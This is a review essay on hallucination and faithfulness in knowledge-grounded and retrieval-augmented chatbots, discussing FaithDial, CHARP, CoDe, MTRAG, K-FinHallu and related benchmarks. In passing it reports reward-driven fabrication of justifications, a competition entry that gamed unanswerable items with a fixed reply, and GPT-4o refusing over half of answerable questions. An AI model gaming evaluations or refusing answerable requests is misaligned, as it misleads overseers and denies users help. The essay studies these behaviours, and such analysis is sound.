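|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base, 250M | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 89 |
| Flan-T5 Large, 780M | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 91 |
| Flan-T5 XL, 3B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 81 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 63 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 7.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

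The zero is therefore an automatic result for four of the six models, and nobody checked it by reading the replies. The change is also smaller than it sounds, since Flan-T5 Base had a rate of 0.5% before any training, when its replies barely resembled the reference replies. Because the measure found so little wrong with the untrained model, it can't show much about what training achieved.

The FactScore results are very different. The three Flan-T5 models hallucinate in 0.0% of replies but score only about 0.1 for consistency, lower than the two models that still hallucinate. One would expect an entailment model to find a reply consistent if it contained no unsupported claims.

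In English, LLaMA's hallucination rate fell to 0.0%, but it also stopped citing anything. Pandya suggests that it avoids hallucination by writing only vague, noncommittal text. But in the paper's own example, LLaMA correctly says that customers can't bring their own liquor to a particular Pizza Hut, then asks a string of questions about a reservation. Another possible explanation is that the reported rate may count citations of passage numbers that don't exist, as the "hallucination penalty" in the reinforcement stage does. A model that cited nothing would then get a perfect score. This is a guess, and the paper instead describes the rate as a check on claims.

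The test that removes passages is the most informative part of the study. About nine in ten of the two smaller Flan-T5 models' citations disappeared when the passage was removed, so these citations depended on it. Mistral kept citing passages that had been removed. It had learned where a citation usually goes, so its citations are useless as evidence that it used the source. Pandya concludes the same about Gemma and suggests that the problem is general to models that, like these two, read the prompt and write the reply as one continuous text. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemma produced no citations on the 100 examples in this test, so its score of zero means little, and LLaMA has the same design but scored 63%.

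### Rewarding faithful replies

The reinforcement stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and a program scores them for factual consistency, correct citations and a few other things. Each reply's advantage is then

$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $R$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

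This stage changed almost nothing, and the hallucination rates stayed the same. Pandya offers several possible reasons, including a short run of 500 steps and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. The formula suggests another. If all four replies cite correctly and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This probably happened often after the earlier stages.

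In other tasks, reinforcement learning has had much larger effects, good or bad depending on the reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained medical agents that search for evidence before they answer. Rewarding only correct answers raised the share of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%. Adding a faithfulness check to the reward lowered that share to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found the same problem in small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text. Training them with GRPO and rewarding only correct answers made their reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was right.

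That paper's remedy scores each reasoning step as well as the answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly penalises unsupported steps and credits valid ones, and reports less hallucination with no loss of correct answers. Neither result shows what would happen in conversation, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* says that its evidence doesn't extend to dialogue. A chatbot discussing surfing usually has no single correct answer to reward, so its training would depend even more on the automatic check of faithfulness.

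Mistral's citations also illustrate a limit of such a check. *MedAgent-R1* distinguishes an answer that the evidence supports from one that the evidence influenced, and acknowledges that its reward can enforce only the first.

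## Does strict faithfulness make a chatbot ignore the conversation?

Training a chatbot to be strictly faithful can make it recite its knowledge instead of answering the question. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) argue that training on FaithDial teaches models to do this, paraphrasing the knowledge and disregarding the dialogue history. They have good evidence that these models often answer badly. It's less clear that the training damages a model's ability to use earlier turns, because the models also do badly when they only need to read the last message.

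Dziri and colleagues wanted FaithDial's wizard to talk about the other speaker's "unique interests", but neither their definition of faithfulness nor their critic takes the conversation history into account. A model could therefore get a perfect score from the critic without using anything the other speaker wrote.

### Taking the history away

Ghaddar and colleagues trained GODEL on FaithDial, then tested it with less and less of the conversation history. GODEL is a version of T5 with extra training on conversations. BLEU measures overlap with the reference reply, and the similarity columns use BERTScore.

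| History at test time | BLEU | Hallucinated, critic (%) | Similarity to reference reply | Similarity to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15.5 | 0.3 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Last three turns | 15.3 | 0.4 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| Last turn | 14.3 | 0.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| None | 13.1 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 82.1 |

In the bottom row, GODEL's input left out the message it was answering. Its BLEU score still fell by only 2.4 points, and the critic detected no hallucination. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude from results like these that the model ignores the history in training and in use.

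That conclusion is a little too strong, because the table is better evidence about FaithDial, whose test replies rarely depend on the history, than about what GODEL can do. The editors wrote each reference reply from a knowledge sentence that a wizard had already picked for that turn, so a paraphrase of the sentence will resemble the reference whatever the other speaker asked. Even a model that used the history well might score only slightly lower without it.

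The researchers also trained a GODEL model without conversation history and then gave it the full history at test time. The critic flagged 8.4% of its replies. The researchers suspect that the model treated the conversation as more knowledge and based its replies on it.

### Adding a distracting fact

CHARP is a test set in which a good reply depends on the conversation. Annotators rewrote 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation data, each in an easy and a hard version, for a total of 2,160. They gave each example a new piece of knowledge of up to 30 words, containing a relevant fact and a distracting one. The two versions differ only in the last message, which is enough to identify the relevant fact in the easy version. In the hard version, the model also has to use something from earlier in the conversation.

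In one example, the speaker has already mentioned that their favourite colour is red. The hard version asks which fruit has the same colour as their favourite, and the easy version asks which fruit is typically red. The knowledge lists some fruits that are typically green and others that are red. Suppose it reads, "Strawberries are typically red, while limes are typically green." A model might then reply in one of three ways:

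- "Strawberries are red" answers the question.
- "Limes are green" gives the wrong fruit.
- "Strawberries are red and limes are green" leaves the speaker to work out the answer.

The knowledge entails all three replies, so a measure based only on the knowledge can't distinguish the good one from the others. Other examples need a small step of reasoning, such as knowing that Paris is in France or that the prehistoric era came before the 16th century.

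The automatic scores were nearly the same on both halves. FLAN-base, a small version of Flan-T5 trained on FaithDial, scored 22.8 BLEU on the easy half and 22.0 on the hard half, and the critic flagged fewer than 2% of its replies on either. Human judges found much bigger problems. The table gives their results as percentages of replies, and the columns from "Both facts" onwards cover only the hard half.

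| Model | Proper answer, easy | Proper answer, hard | Both facts | Distracting fact only | Claims ignorance | Answers but adds outside information | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, FaithDial | 23 | 10 | 49 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| GODEL-base, FaithDial | 21 | 13 | 36 | 31 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B, FaithDial | 36 | 27 | 35 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, three examples | 26 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 41 |
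| Mixtral, three examples | 71 | 64 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), three examples | 66 | 56 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 21 |

The bottom three models were not trained on FaithDial. Their prompt contained three conversations from it and an instruction not to add anything to the knowledge. They added outside information much more often than the trained models did, but the two larger ones gave far more proper answers.

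An example from Ghaddar and colleagues shows the trained models' most common error. A speaker whose sister is a baker in France wonders whether she could work in another country with great opportunities for bakers. According to the knowledge, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany has about 10,000. FLAN-base gives both figures without suggesting anything, while the reference reply suggests moving to Germany.

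### How much of the failure concerns the history?

FLAN-base answered only 23% of the easy half of CHARP properly, even though those questions don't require any earlier turn. Ghaddar and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on the easy half would point to a mismatch between CHARP and the model's training data. An obvious candidate is that the knowledge in FaithDial is normally a sentence the reply should convey, whereas a good reply in CHARP has to leave half of it out. A model could therefore fail because it has learned to use all the knowledge it is given.

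The two versions of Llama-2-7B are the best check on this because they start from the same model. Without FaithDial training, Llama never gave only the distracting fact, and it repeated both facts in 12% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones. After the training, it gave only the distracting fact in about 20% of both easy and hard cases and repeated both facts in about a third. The two-fact format is therefore not confusing in itself. The difference came from training on FaithDial, since the untrained version also saw FaithDial examples in its prompt.

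Whether training on FaithDial did more harm than good depends on which replies count as answers. In the easy half, the trained Llama gave more fully proper answers than the untrained version, 36% against 26%. But if replies that answer the question and then add outside information also count, the untrained version answered 60% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, compared with 36% and 27% for the trained version.

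The trained models also seem to have made little use of even the last message. Among replies in the easy half that gave either the right fact in a proper answer or the distracting fact, FLAN-base gave the right one in 23 of every 43, GODEL in 21 of every 53 and the trained Llama in 36 of every 56, compared with 71 of every 72 for Mixtral. Picking one of the two facts at random would be right half the time.

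The gap between the easy and hard halves is the cleanest measure of whether a model can use earlier turns, and it doesn't clearly favour the untrained models. The trained models scored 13, 8 and 9 points lower on the hard half, and the untrained ones 13, 7 and 10 points lower. Similar drops don't prove equal skill, because a model that rarely answers properly has less room to drop. The trained models also didn't ignore the conversation completely. FLAN-base replied that it didn't know in 3% of easy cases and 14% of hard ones, and since only the last message had changed, that message must have affected its replies. FaithDial's editors had written such admissions for questions that the knowledge couldn't answer, and FLAN-base apparently used them when it failed to connect the question with an earlier turn.

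CHARP's results are compatible with the ratings in the FaithDial paper, where people found T5 more cooperative after training on FaithDial than after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. When the knowledge is one fact that suits the question, relaying it is usually a decent answer. The habit of relaying knowledge becomes a problem when a system retrieves more than it needs, as most systems do.

### When the critic flags a correct reply

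The FaithDial critic flagged 16.0% of CHARP's correct replies as hallucinated, compared with 0.4% of FaithDial's own reference replies. It flagged only 0.6% of GODEL's replies to the hard half of CHARP, although people judged just 13% of those replies to be proper answers.

Ghaddar and colleagues blame the critic and the other measures used with FaithDial, because they reward a model for concentrating on the knowledge. Some of the critic's flags may still be correct by FaithDial's definition. A good reply in CHARP often draws on the history, so the knowledge alone may not entail it. For example, a sentence about German bakeries doesn't entail that someone's sister could move to Germany. If so, the definition itself conflicts with answering the question, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help.

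Ghaddar and colleagues also think the critic is too sensitive to wording, because it flagged 55.2% of ChatGPT's replies on ordinary FaithDial examples, while their evaluators noted that ChatGPT tended to give the right meaning in different words. Their results on CHARP's hard half don't show the critic overcounting in this way. It flagged 16.3% of Mixtral's replies and 22.8% of ChatGPT's, and people found outside information or a severe error in similar shares, 18% and 25%, although the critic may have flagged different replies.

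A judge given the conversation history is much better at recognising these failures. GPT-4 Turbo, given the whole conversation, the knowledge and the correct reply, agreed with people on how to categorise replies, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 depending on the model. Having the correct reply made the task easier, but none is available when a chatbot is in use.

### Later tests of history use

In *CHARPEVAL*, the same team (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025) turned CHARP into a multiple-choice test. Annotators wrote five wrong replies to go with each correct one. One uses the distracting fact, another uses a true fact that isn't in the knowledge, and a third is a common expression such as "The best thing since sliced bread." A model passes if it gives the correct reply a higher probability than any of the wrong ones.

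None of the models did well. The best score on the hard half was 49.8%, from Qwen2.5 32B, compared with about 17% for guessing. The most common error was choosing the distracting fact, which Qwen2.5 72B did in 33% of hard cases. These were general models, so this error isn't limited to models trained on FaithDial.

But CHARPEVAL is weak evidence about how models handle the conversation history. Most models' scores on the easy and hard halves were within about three points of each other, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better on the hard half when its prompt had no examples. If the earlier turns were the obstacle, models should have done much better on the easy half. The scoring method is probably part of the problem, because a sentence can be improbable as a whole even if its content is right. When Mixtral wrote its own replies for CHARP, it seldom gave the distracting fact and properly answered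 64% of the hard cases. In CHARPEVAL, a Mixtral model ranked the correct reply first in at most 49.7% of the hard cases.

A chatbot may not need much of a real conversation's history to reply well. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on logs of people's chats with assistants, and estimated that 36.4% of users' messages after the first can stand alone. GPT-5, used as a judge, often rated replies based on only the last exchange as highly as replies based on the full history, but it rated replies based on no history substantially lower. So GODEL's small loss when it kept only the last turn of a conversation isn't alarming in itself.

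Huang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a model relies too much on its own earlier replies. In one chat, a user gets code for a plotting method called UMAP and later asks for a different method, t-SNE. The model carries over a setting that suited only UMAP, which causes a bug. Without its earlier reply in the prompt, it writes correct code. These chats had no supplied knowledge sentence, but a knowledge-grounded chatbot could repeat its own earlier hallucinations in the same way.

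*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies models that also take images or audio. Questions that the models readily answered in isolation became substantially harder inside a conversation. The models sometimes recovered the relevant part of the history but failed to apply it, or used a different source from the one the question was about. Using the wrong source resembles choosing the wrong fact in CHARP.

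### The trade-off before FaithDial

Models not trained on FaithDial also show a conflict between faithfulness and conversation. K2R's replies seemed less engaging than a one-step system's, and annotators in the 2022 audit found many of CTRL's replies uncooperative. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced the conflict by deleting words from the input of a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Deleting parts of the conversation history made the replies score higher for entailment by the knowledge and lower for how well they followed the conversation. Deleting parts of the knowledge had the opposite effect.

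People then rated 100 replies from each of several systems, on scales from 0 to 1. Control codes raised T5's score for being supported by the knowledge from 0.880 to 0.907 and lowered its score for fitting the conversation from 0.761 to 0.718. In this sample, the drop in fit is better established, at nearly two standard errors, than the gain in support, which is less than one.

Chawla and colleagues tried to improve both support from the knowledge and fit with the conversation by having the model write a short plan, such as a list of keywords, before its reply. A second model could edit the plan to improve the automatic scores. Editing one type of plan nine times raised the entailment score from 0.543 to 0.802, but people's rating of support rose only from 0.830 to 0.870, and their rating of fit fell from 0.748 to 0.719. In one case, the original reply expressed uncertainty, then said that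 iguanas range in length including their tail. After the edits it became "yes they can range in length including their tail". The automatic fit score came from DialoGPT, a conversational model that tends to give short, bland replies a high probability. It scored T5's replies above the original human replies.

### Mixing two predictions

CoDe, the decoding method in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, aims for replies that are faithful and also natural, varied and responsive. Like context-aware decoding, it runs the model with and without the knowledge at each step. Let $z_K(w)$ and $z_0(w)$ be the logits of token $w$ from the two runs. CoDe chooses from

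$$p(w)=\operatorname{softmax}\big[\alpha\,z_K(w)+(1-\alpha)\,z_0(w)\big],$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Context-aware decoding uses the same formula with $\alpha$ above 1, so it subtracts the prediction made without the knowledge, whereas CoDe adds some of it back. The idea is that this prediction contains the conversational phrasing that a model tends to lose when it has a source to copy.

The weight changes at every step:

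$$\alpha=\frac{\delta\,C_K}{C_0+\delta\,C_K},\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H}},\qquad \delta=\gamma e^{D}.$$

$C$ is the model's confidence in each run. It rises with the top token's probability, $p_{\max}$, and falls with the entropy, $H$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 3. If the two runs are equally confident and their predictions are identical, $\alpha$ is $3/(1+3)=0.75$. The weight on the knowledge rises when the predictions diverge, because that suggests a conflict, and falls when the model is more confident without the knowledge.

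This mixing can make a reply less faithful. In the earlier example with two tokens, A and B, the knowledge supports A. Ordinary decoding gave A a probability of 0.38, and context-aware decoding raised it to 0.88. CoDe's formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, which lowers A's probability to 0.18.

CoDe therefore rescores the leading candidates in a second stage. With the recommended setting, the probability above makes up 40% of a token's score. Another 30% is the token's similarity in meaning to the closest token in the knowledge, and the last 30% is how strongly the model's attention links it to the knowledge. In the example, A overtakes B if the sum of its similarity and attention scores exceeds B's by more than about 0.85.

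The table gives automatic results for Llama-2-7B on FaithDial. Higher is better in every column. "Coherence" is the similarity between the reply and the conversation. "Non-copying" is higher for replies that use words from the knowledge without copying long stretches of it. HalluJudge is a language model trained to detect hallucination.

| Decoding | Diversity | Coherence | Non-copying | FaithDial critic | HalluJudge |
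|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 86.9 |
| Nucleus sampling | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 23.4 | 79.7 |
| Context-aware | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 32.1 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 90.8 |
| CoDe without rescoring | 35.6 | 58.0 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 85.5 |

CoDe is as faithful as context-aware decoding and avoids that method's losses in the first three columns of the table. Without the rescoring stage, it is about as faithful as greedy decoding, so most of its gain in faithfulness comes from rescoring. Coherence is only 0.3 higher than with greedy decoding, so the table contains hardly any evidence that CoDe responds better to the other speaker. The gains in faithfulness are also smaller on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, where CoDe raised the critic's score from 36.6 to 36.9.

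Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial examples for naturalness, creativity and faithfulness. They preferred CoDe to greedy decoding 1.5 times as often as the reverse for naturalness, and 1.25 times as often for creativity. They preferred CoDe to context-aware decoding 5.5 times as often as the reverse for creativity. They rated CoDe significantly more faithful than the other methods, with moderate agreement. They did not separately rate whether a reply answered the question.

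CoDe's success may come partly from a looser definition of faithfulness. The paper defines it as being consistent with the knowledge and not contradicting it, so a reply can add information. In the paper's example of an ideal reply, someone asks whether the chatbot knew that the basketball player Stephen Curry has a brother. The knowledge is about Seth Curry's three-pointers in the 2021 playoffs and his trade to the Charlotte Hornets. The reply confirms that Seth is Stephen's brother and adds that he has played for several teams, including the Hornets. It's a good answer, but it is partly hallucinated by FaithDial's definition because the two sentences of knowledge don't mention that the men are related.

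The conversations used to test CoDe also lack CHARP's deliberately distracting facts. In the fruit example, the rescoring stage would favour "limes" as well as "strawberries", since both words occur in the knowledge. The choice between them would depend on how well the underlying model used the conversation.

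## What happens when the knowledge is long, incomplete or at odds with what the model remembers?

Most of the experiments so far gave the reply generator one correct sentence. A deployed chatbot usually gets several retrieved passages at each turn, and some or all of them may be irrelevant. When researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, the models rarely misstated their passages. Far more often, they refused to answer questions that the passages answered, or answered questions that the passages didn't cover. We can learn much less from these conversational tests about how models handle passages that contradict their memory.

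### Conversations with live retrieval

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that IBM Research built from 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns each. The conversations draw on Wikipedia, government websites, a financial advice forum and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

Hired annotators wrote the questions while talking to a working chatbot. At every turn, they corrected the passages the search had returned and then edited the chatbot's reply, which needed changes in 92% of turns. A conversation used about 17 different relevant passages on average, so a model can't rely only on what it retrieved at the start. Each of the 842 test items contains a conversation up to one of the user's messages, and the model has to write the next reply.

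The edited replies serve as reference answers. Annotators had to keep them faithful to either the passages or earlier turns, a looser rule than the FaithDial paper's.

### Follow-up questions

Retrieval can fail on a follow-up question before the chatbot starts generating a reply. In an example from Katsis and colleagues, a user asks who runs Apple, learns that it is Tim Cook, and then types "its address?" Those two words don't identify the company, so they make a poor search query. Searching with the whole conversation often brought back the same passages again and again, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the message as a full question, "What is the address of Apple Inc?", and searched for that.

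Rewriting helped, but search still worked much less well for later questions in a conversation than for opening ones. The best search engine's top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and 47% for later ones. Pronouns and other references to earlier turns explain only a small part of that drop, because the figure was 48% for later questions that made sense on their own and 42% for those that didn't. A likelier reason is that the opening questions were easier to match to a page because they came from existing question sets or from documents the annotators had in front of them.

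*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), IBM's successor to MTRAG, contains 666 test items in six subject areas, including banking and telecommunications. Among the questions with at least a partial answer in the documents, 46% depend on earlier turns, compared with 18% in MTRAG. Rewriting raised the share of relevant passages found from 39% to 52% for questions that depend on earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for the rest. Current rewriting therefore handles references to earlier turns, such as "its address?", fairly well, but about half of the relevant passages are still missed for other reasons.

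### Irrelevant passages

A generator given extra passages may use the wrong ones. To measure this, Katsis and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with only the passages that annotators had marked as relevant, with those passages plus enough irrelevant or less relevant ones to make five, and with the top five search results. They used the 426 items that had at most two relevant passages, to leave room for the extra ones.

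Their scores treat refusals separately, since "I don't know" shares no words with any passage. Let $\phi$ be the ordinary score of a reply. A judge that is right over 97% of the time first decides whether the reply declines to answer, and then

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}\phi & \text{if an answer exists, at least in part, and the reply attempts one},\\ 1 & \text{if no answer exists and the reply declines},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

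The table gives two scores from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is a language-model judge's estimate of how well the passages support the reply. Overlap combines measures of the reply's similarity to the reference answer and to the passages.

| Replies from | Faithfulness: relevant only | With extra passages | Search results | Overlap: relevant only | With extra passages | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
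| Annotators (reference) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Katsis and colleagues conclude that the noise hurts generation. Overlap did fall for all nine models when they received extra passages, but no model's faithfulness score fell, and eight of the nine rose. The models may have included supported material that the annotators had left out, much as models in CHARP recited the distracting fact along with the relevant one. Or a larger amount of text may happen to support more of what a model would have written anyway. Either way, the irrelevant passages in this experiment made the replies worse at answering the question.

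In the search-results column, the score for the annotators' own answers drops to 0.67 because the search often missed the passages that supported them. GPT-4o scores nearly as high, at 0.65, so the scores in this column mostly reflect how well the search worked.

People also rated replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on a scale of 1 to 4. On questions with at least a partial answer, both models averaged 3.5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.8 for the reference answers. The automatic faithfulness score barely correlated with which reply people preferred (0.01). The correlation was also low, at 0.33, for a judge that compared replies with the reference answer.

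Nearly all the models also did worse after the first turn, even when they received the right passages. The researchers attributed this to the models having to interpret each question in light of the preceding conversation.

### How K-FinHallu builds its hallucinations

A search engine nearly always returns something, and passages on the right subject can look like evidence even when they don't contain the answer. The model has to detect when the answer is missing, but instructions that encourage caution can lead it to overlook an answer that is there.

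Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, tested both errors in conversations about Korean finance. They started from public financial documents that came with questions, answers and the exact span of text behind each answer. They then built the benchmark in five steps:

1. One copy of GPT-4o plays the user. It picks a related question from the same document or from similar passages, or writes a new one, and rephrases it with the pronouns and omissions of ordinary conversation. From the fourth turn on, it sometimes asks the assistant to confirm something said earlier.
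2. Another copy plays the assistant and answers from the right passage and the marked span.
3. A program assembles up to ten passages for the turn. An answerable question gets the right passage among others. An unanswerable one gets only *hard negatives*, which resemble the question but lack the answer.
4. A language model scores the dialogues and discards about a quarter. People review and correct the rest of the test set.
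5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each insert a hallucination into a copy of the dialogue, usually by changing a few words of one reply. People check these too.

The test set has 808 samples, half of them faithful. A made-up example shows the five types of error. A user asks for the interest rate on a loan, and the passage says that borrowers under 35 pay 3%.

| Type | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
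| Contradictory | The reply | "Borrowers under 35 pay 5%." |
| Unverifiable | The reply | "They pay 3%, the lowest rate of any bank." |
| Irrelevance | The reply | "The loan is for people under 35." |
| False refusal | The reply | "The documents don't give a rate." |
| False acceptance | The passages | "Borrowers under 35 pay 3%", but no passage gives the rate any more |

False acceptance is created by removing the support for a correct reply from the passages without changing the reply. The reply is still true, but nothing in the passages backs it up.

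Cho and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than most of the literature. K-FinHallu counts irrelevant replies as hallucinations even when they are fully supported, though such replies would be uncooperative under the earlier audit's terms. It also counts false refusals, which may contain no claim about finance.

### What the models did when nobody inserted an error

Besides testing detectors with inserted errors, Cho and colleagues had two models write their own replies to the 404 faithful samples. GPT-5 mini judged the replies, and a keyword search identified refusals. The percentages here are based on 352 answerable and 52 unanswerable questions, counts implied by the paper's accuracy figures.

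| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refused an answerable question | 186 of 352 (53%) | 3 of 352 (1%) |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 14 of 52 (27%) | 44 of 52 (85%) |
| Contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant | 14 | 21 |

The two models made nearly opposite mistakes. GPT-4o refused to answer more than half of the questions it could have answered, although another copy of GPT-4o had written the original replies when shown the right passage and span. Gemini almost never refused, so it answered most of the questions whose answers were not in the passages.

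A single hallucination rate would hide this. By the paper's count, GPT-4o hallucinated 214 times and Gemini 68, yet a bank that worried mainly about invented answers might well prefer GPT-4o. The keyword search could also have counted some partial answers as refusals, and a different prompt would probably move both models along the same trade-off.

A deployed Korean financial chatbot had a different mix of errors. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies as faulty in some way, and the researchers' partners examined 434 of those closely. They confirmed 224 hallucinations, including 65 false acceptances, 11 false refusals and 73 with fabricated details. Cho and colleagues estimate that the chatbot hallucinated in about 21.9% of its replies. The estimate assumes that the 434 are typical of the 960 and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the replies they didn't flag.

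### Detecting a justified refusal

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the existing models at telling K-FinHallu's faithful samples from its hallucinated ones, with an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.823 for GPT-5 and 0.733 for GPT-4o. All of them had more trouble when they also had to judge whether a refusal was justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 68.3% of refusals correctly, GPT-5 62.5% and GPT-4o 37.5%. The commercial models mostly recognised unjustified refusals but tended to mark justified ones as errors too. Using such a judge to reward a chatbot in training could teach it to answer when it shouldn't.

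Cho and colleagues then trained the small Qwen3 8B on 2,624 samples that the same process had produced from other institutions' documents. When the training data included reasons for each label, overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, ahead of GPT-5's 85.5%. The model even got 75.0% of refusals right. This result has the same weakness as the FaithDial critic's good scores, because the detector was trained and tested on errors made in the same way. Detection also depends on which model made the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of the irrelevant replies inserted by GPT-4o but only 68% of those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually swapped in neighbouring facts from the same document.

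### A shared task with a shortcut

IBM also turned MTRAG into a competition at SemEval-2026, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. ACL's *Call for Participation* scheduled the evaluation for January 2026. Teams could enter for retrieving passages, for replying from passages that annotators had chosen, or for retrieving passages and replying from them. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the ranking for replies used the harmonic mean of the faithfulness score, the overlap score and a language-model judge's comparison with the reference answer.

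Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) placed first of 26 teams in the contest with chosen passages, as they describe in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. In their system, seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini picked the one it judged most faithful. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the strongest baseline, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

But all 97 unanswerable questions, 19% of the test, came with no passages. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed this and had their system reply "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which earned a perfect score on every one. To their credit, they report this and recommend adding distracting passages in future. They also argue that the shortcut doesn't explain their success, because the system beat its best single model on answerable questions alone. But that lead was tiny, at 0.785 to 0.782. On the full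 test, as scored by the team's own judge, the lead was 0.819 to 0.748, and most of it probably came from the fixed reply.

MTRAG has the same gap when models receive only relevant passages, because unanswerable questions have none. Rosenthal and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models now often decline to answer such questions, a marked improvement over the models in the original study. However, their experiments follow MTRAG's design, so the models had no passages when they declined. K-FinHallu's hard negatives are closer to what a search engine returns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 85% of the time when given them.

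### Vague questions

Sometimes the passages hold several answers because the question has several meanings. MTRAG-UN includes such questions, for example one about an unnamed fast-food chain. Some come with passages that fit different readings, and a good reply lists the options or asks which one the user means. The models were told to ask for clarification when a question was too vague, but they still did consistently badly because they tended to pick a plausible reading and answer it.

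Such a reply can be entirely faithful. If three companies' pages each give a different overdraft fee, the passages support any of the three, and comparing the reply with them gives no reason to reject it. The shared task's winning system, which picked the most faithful of seven replies, scored 0.367 on vague questions, slightly better than picking a reply at random (0.348) but slightly worse than GLM-4.6 alone, prompted with four worked examples (0.381). Bondarenko and colleagues think their judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification.

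The four examples also worked better than instructions. GLM-4.6 scored 0.34 on vague questions when it had only a carefully refined prompt. The test had only 78 such questions, so all of these differences are uncertain.

### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

When a passage disagrees with what the model learned in training, ordinary decoding has no rule for choosing between them. Which one the reply follows depends on how strongly the model learned the old fact and how strongly it was trained to follow supplied text.

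Single questions are the best way to isolate the effect of a conflict between the supplied knowledge and what the model remembers. When Shi and colleagues tested models with altered documents, LLaMA rarely gave the altered answer under ordinary decoding, while FLAN-T5 usually did. The husky conversation showed that a dialogue model can also follow an invented source, but it was a single chosen example.

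MTRAG and K-FinHallu don't isolate conflicts between the supplied knowledge and the model's memory. Many of MTRAG's passages come from Wikipedia, which the models have probably read, so a correct reply could come from either the passage or memory. K-FinHallu contains contradictions, but the researchers made them by editing the reply. A detector can learn to spot such replies, but this doesn't show whether a model's memory would have led it to write them.

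Scores on separate tests suggest that remembering facts and staying within a text are different skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for 15 models. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 57.1% of factual questions from memory, but only 36.2% of its replies about supplied documents passed the grounding test. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory and 58.3% with documents. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but a little lower with documents (69.0% against 74.2%). The documents weren't written to contradict what the models knew, so conflict can't explain these gaps.

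In a conversation, unlike with a single question, retrieved knowledge can conflict with the chatbot's earlier replies. Suppose a search finds nothing, and a chatbot says from memory that a museum closes at six. Later the user asks again, and the search returns a page that gives the closing time as five. The model's memory and its earlier message now both support six. MTRAG's rule accepts support from passages or earlier turns, so either answer could count as faithful. K-FinHallu treats a conflict with either the passages or earlier turns as a contradiction, so its rule, read literally, rejects both answers. Its faithful dialogues avoid the problem because they contain no earlier mistakes.

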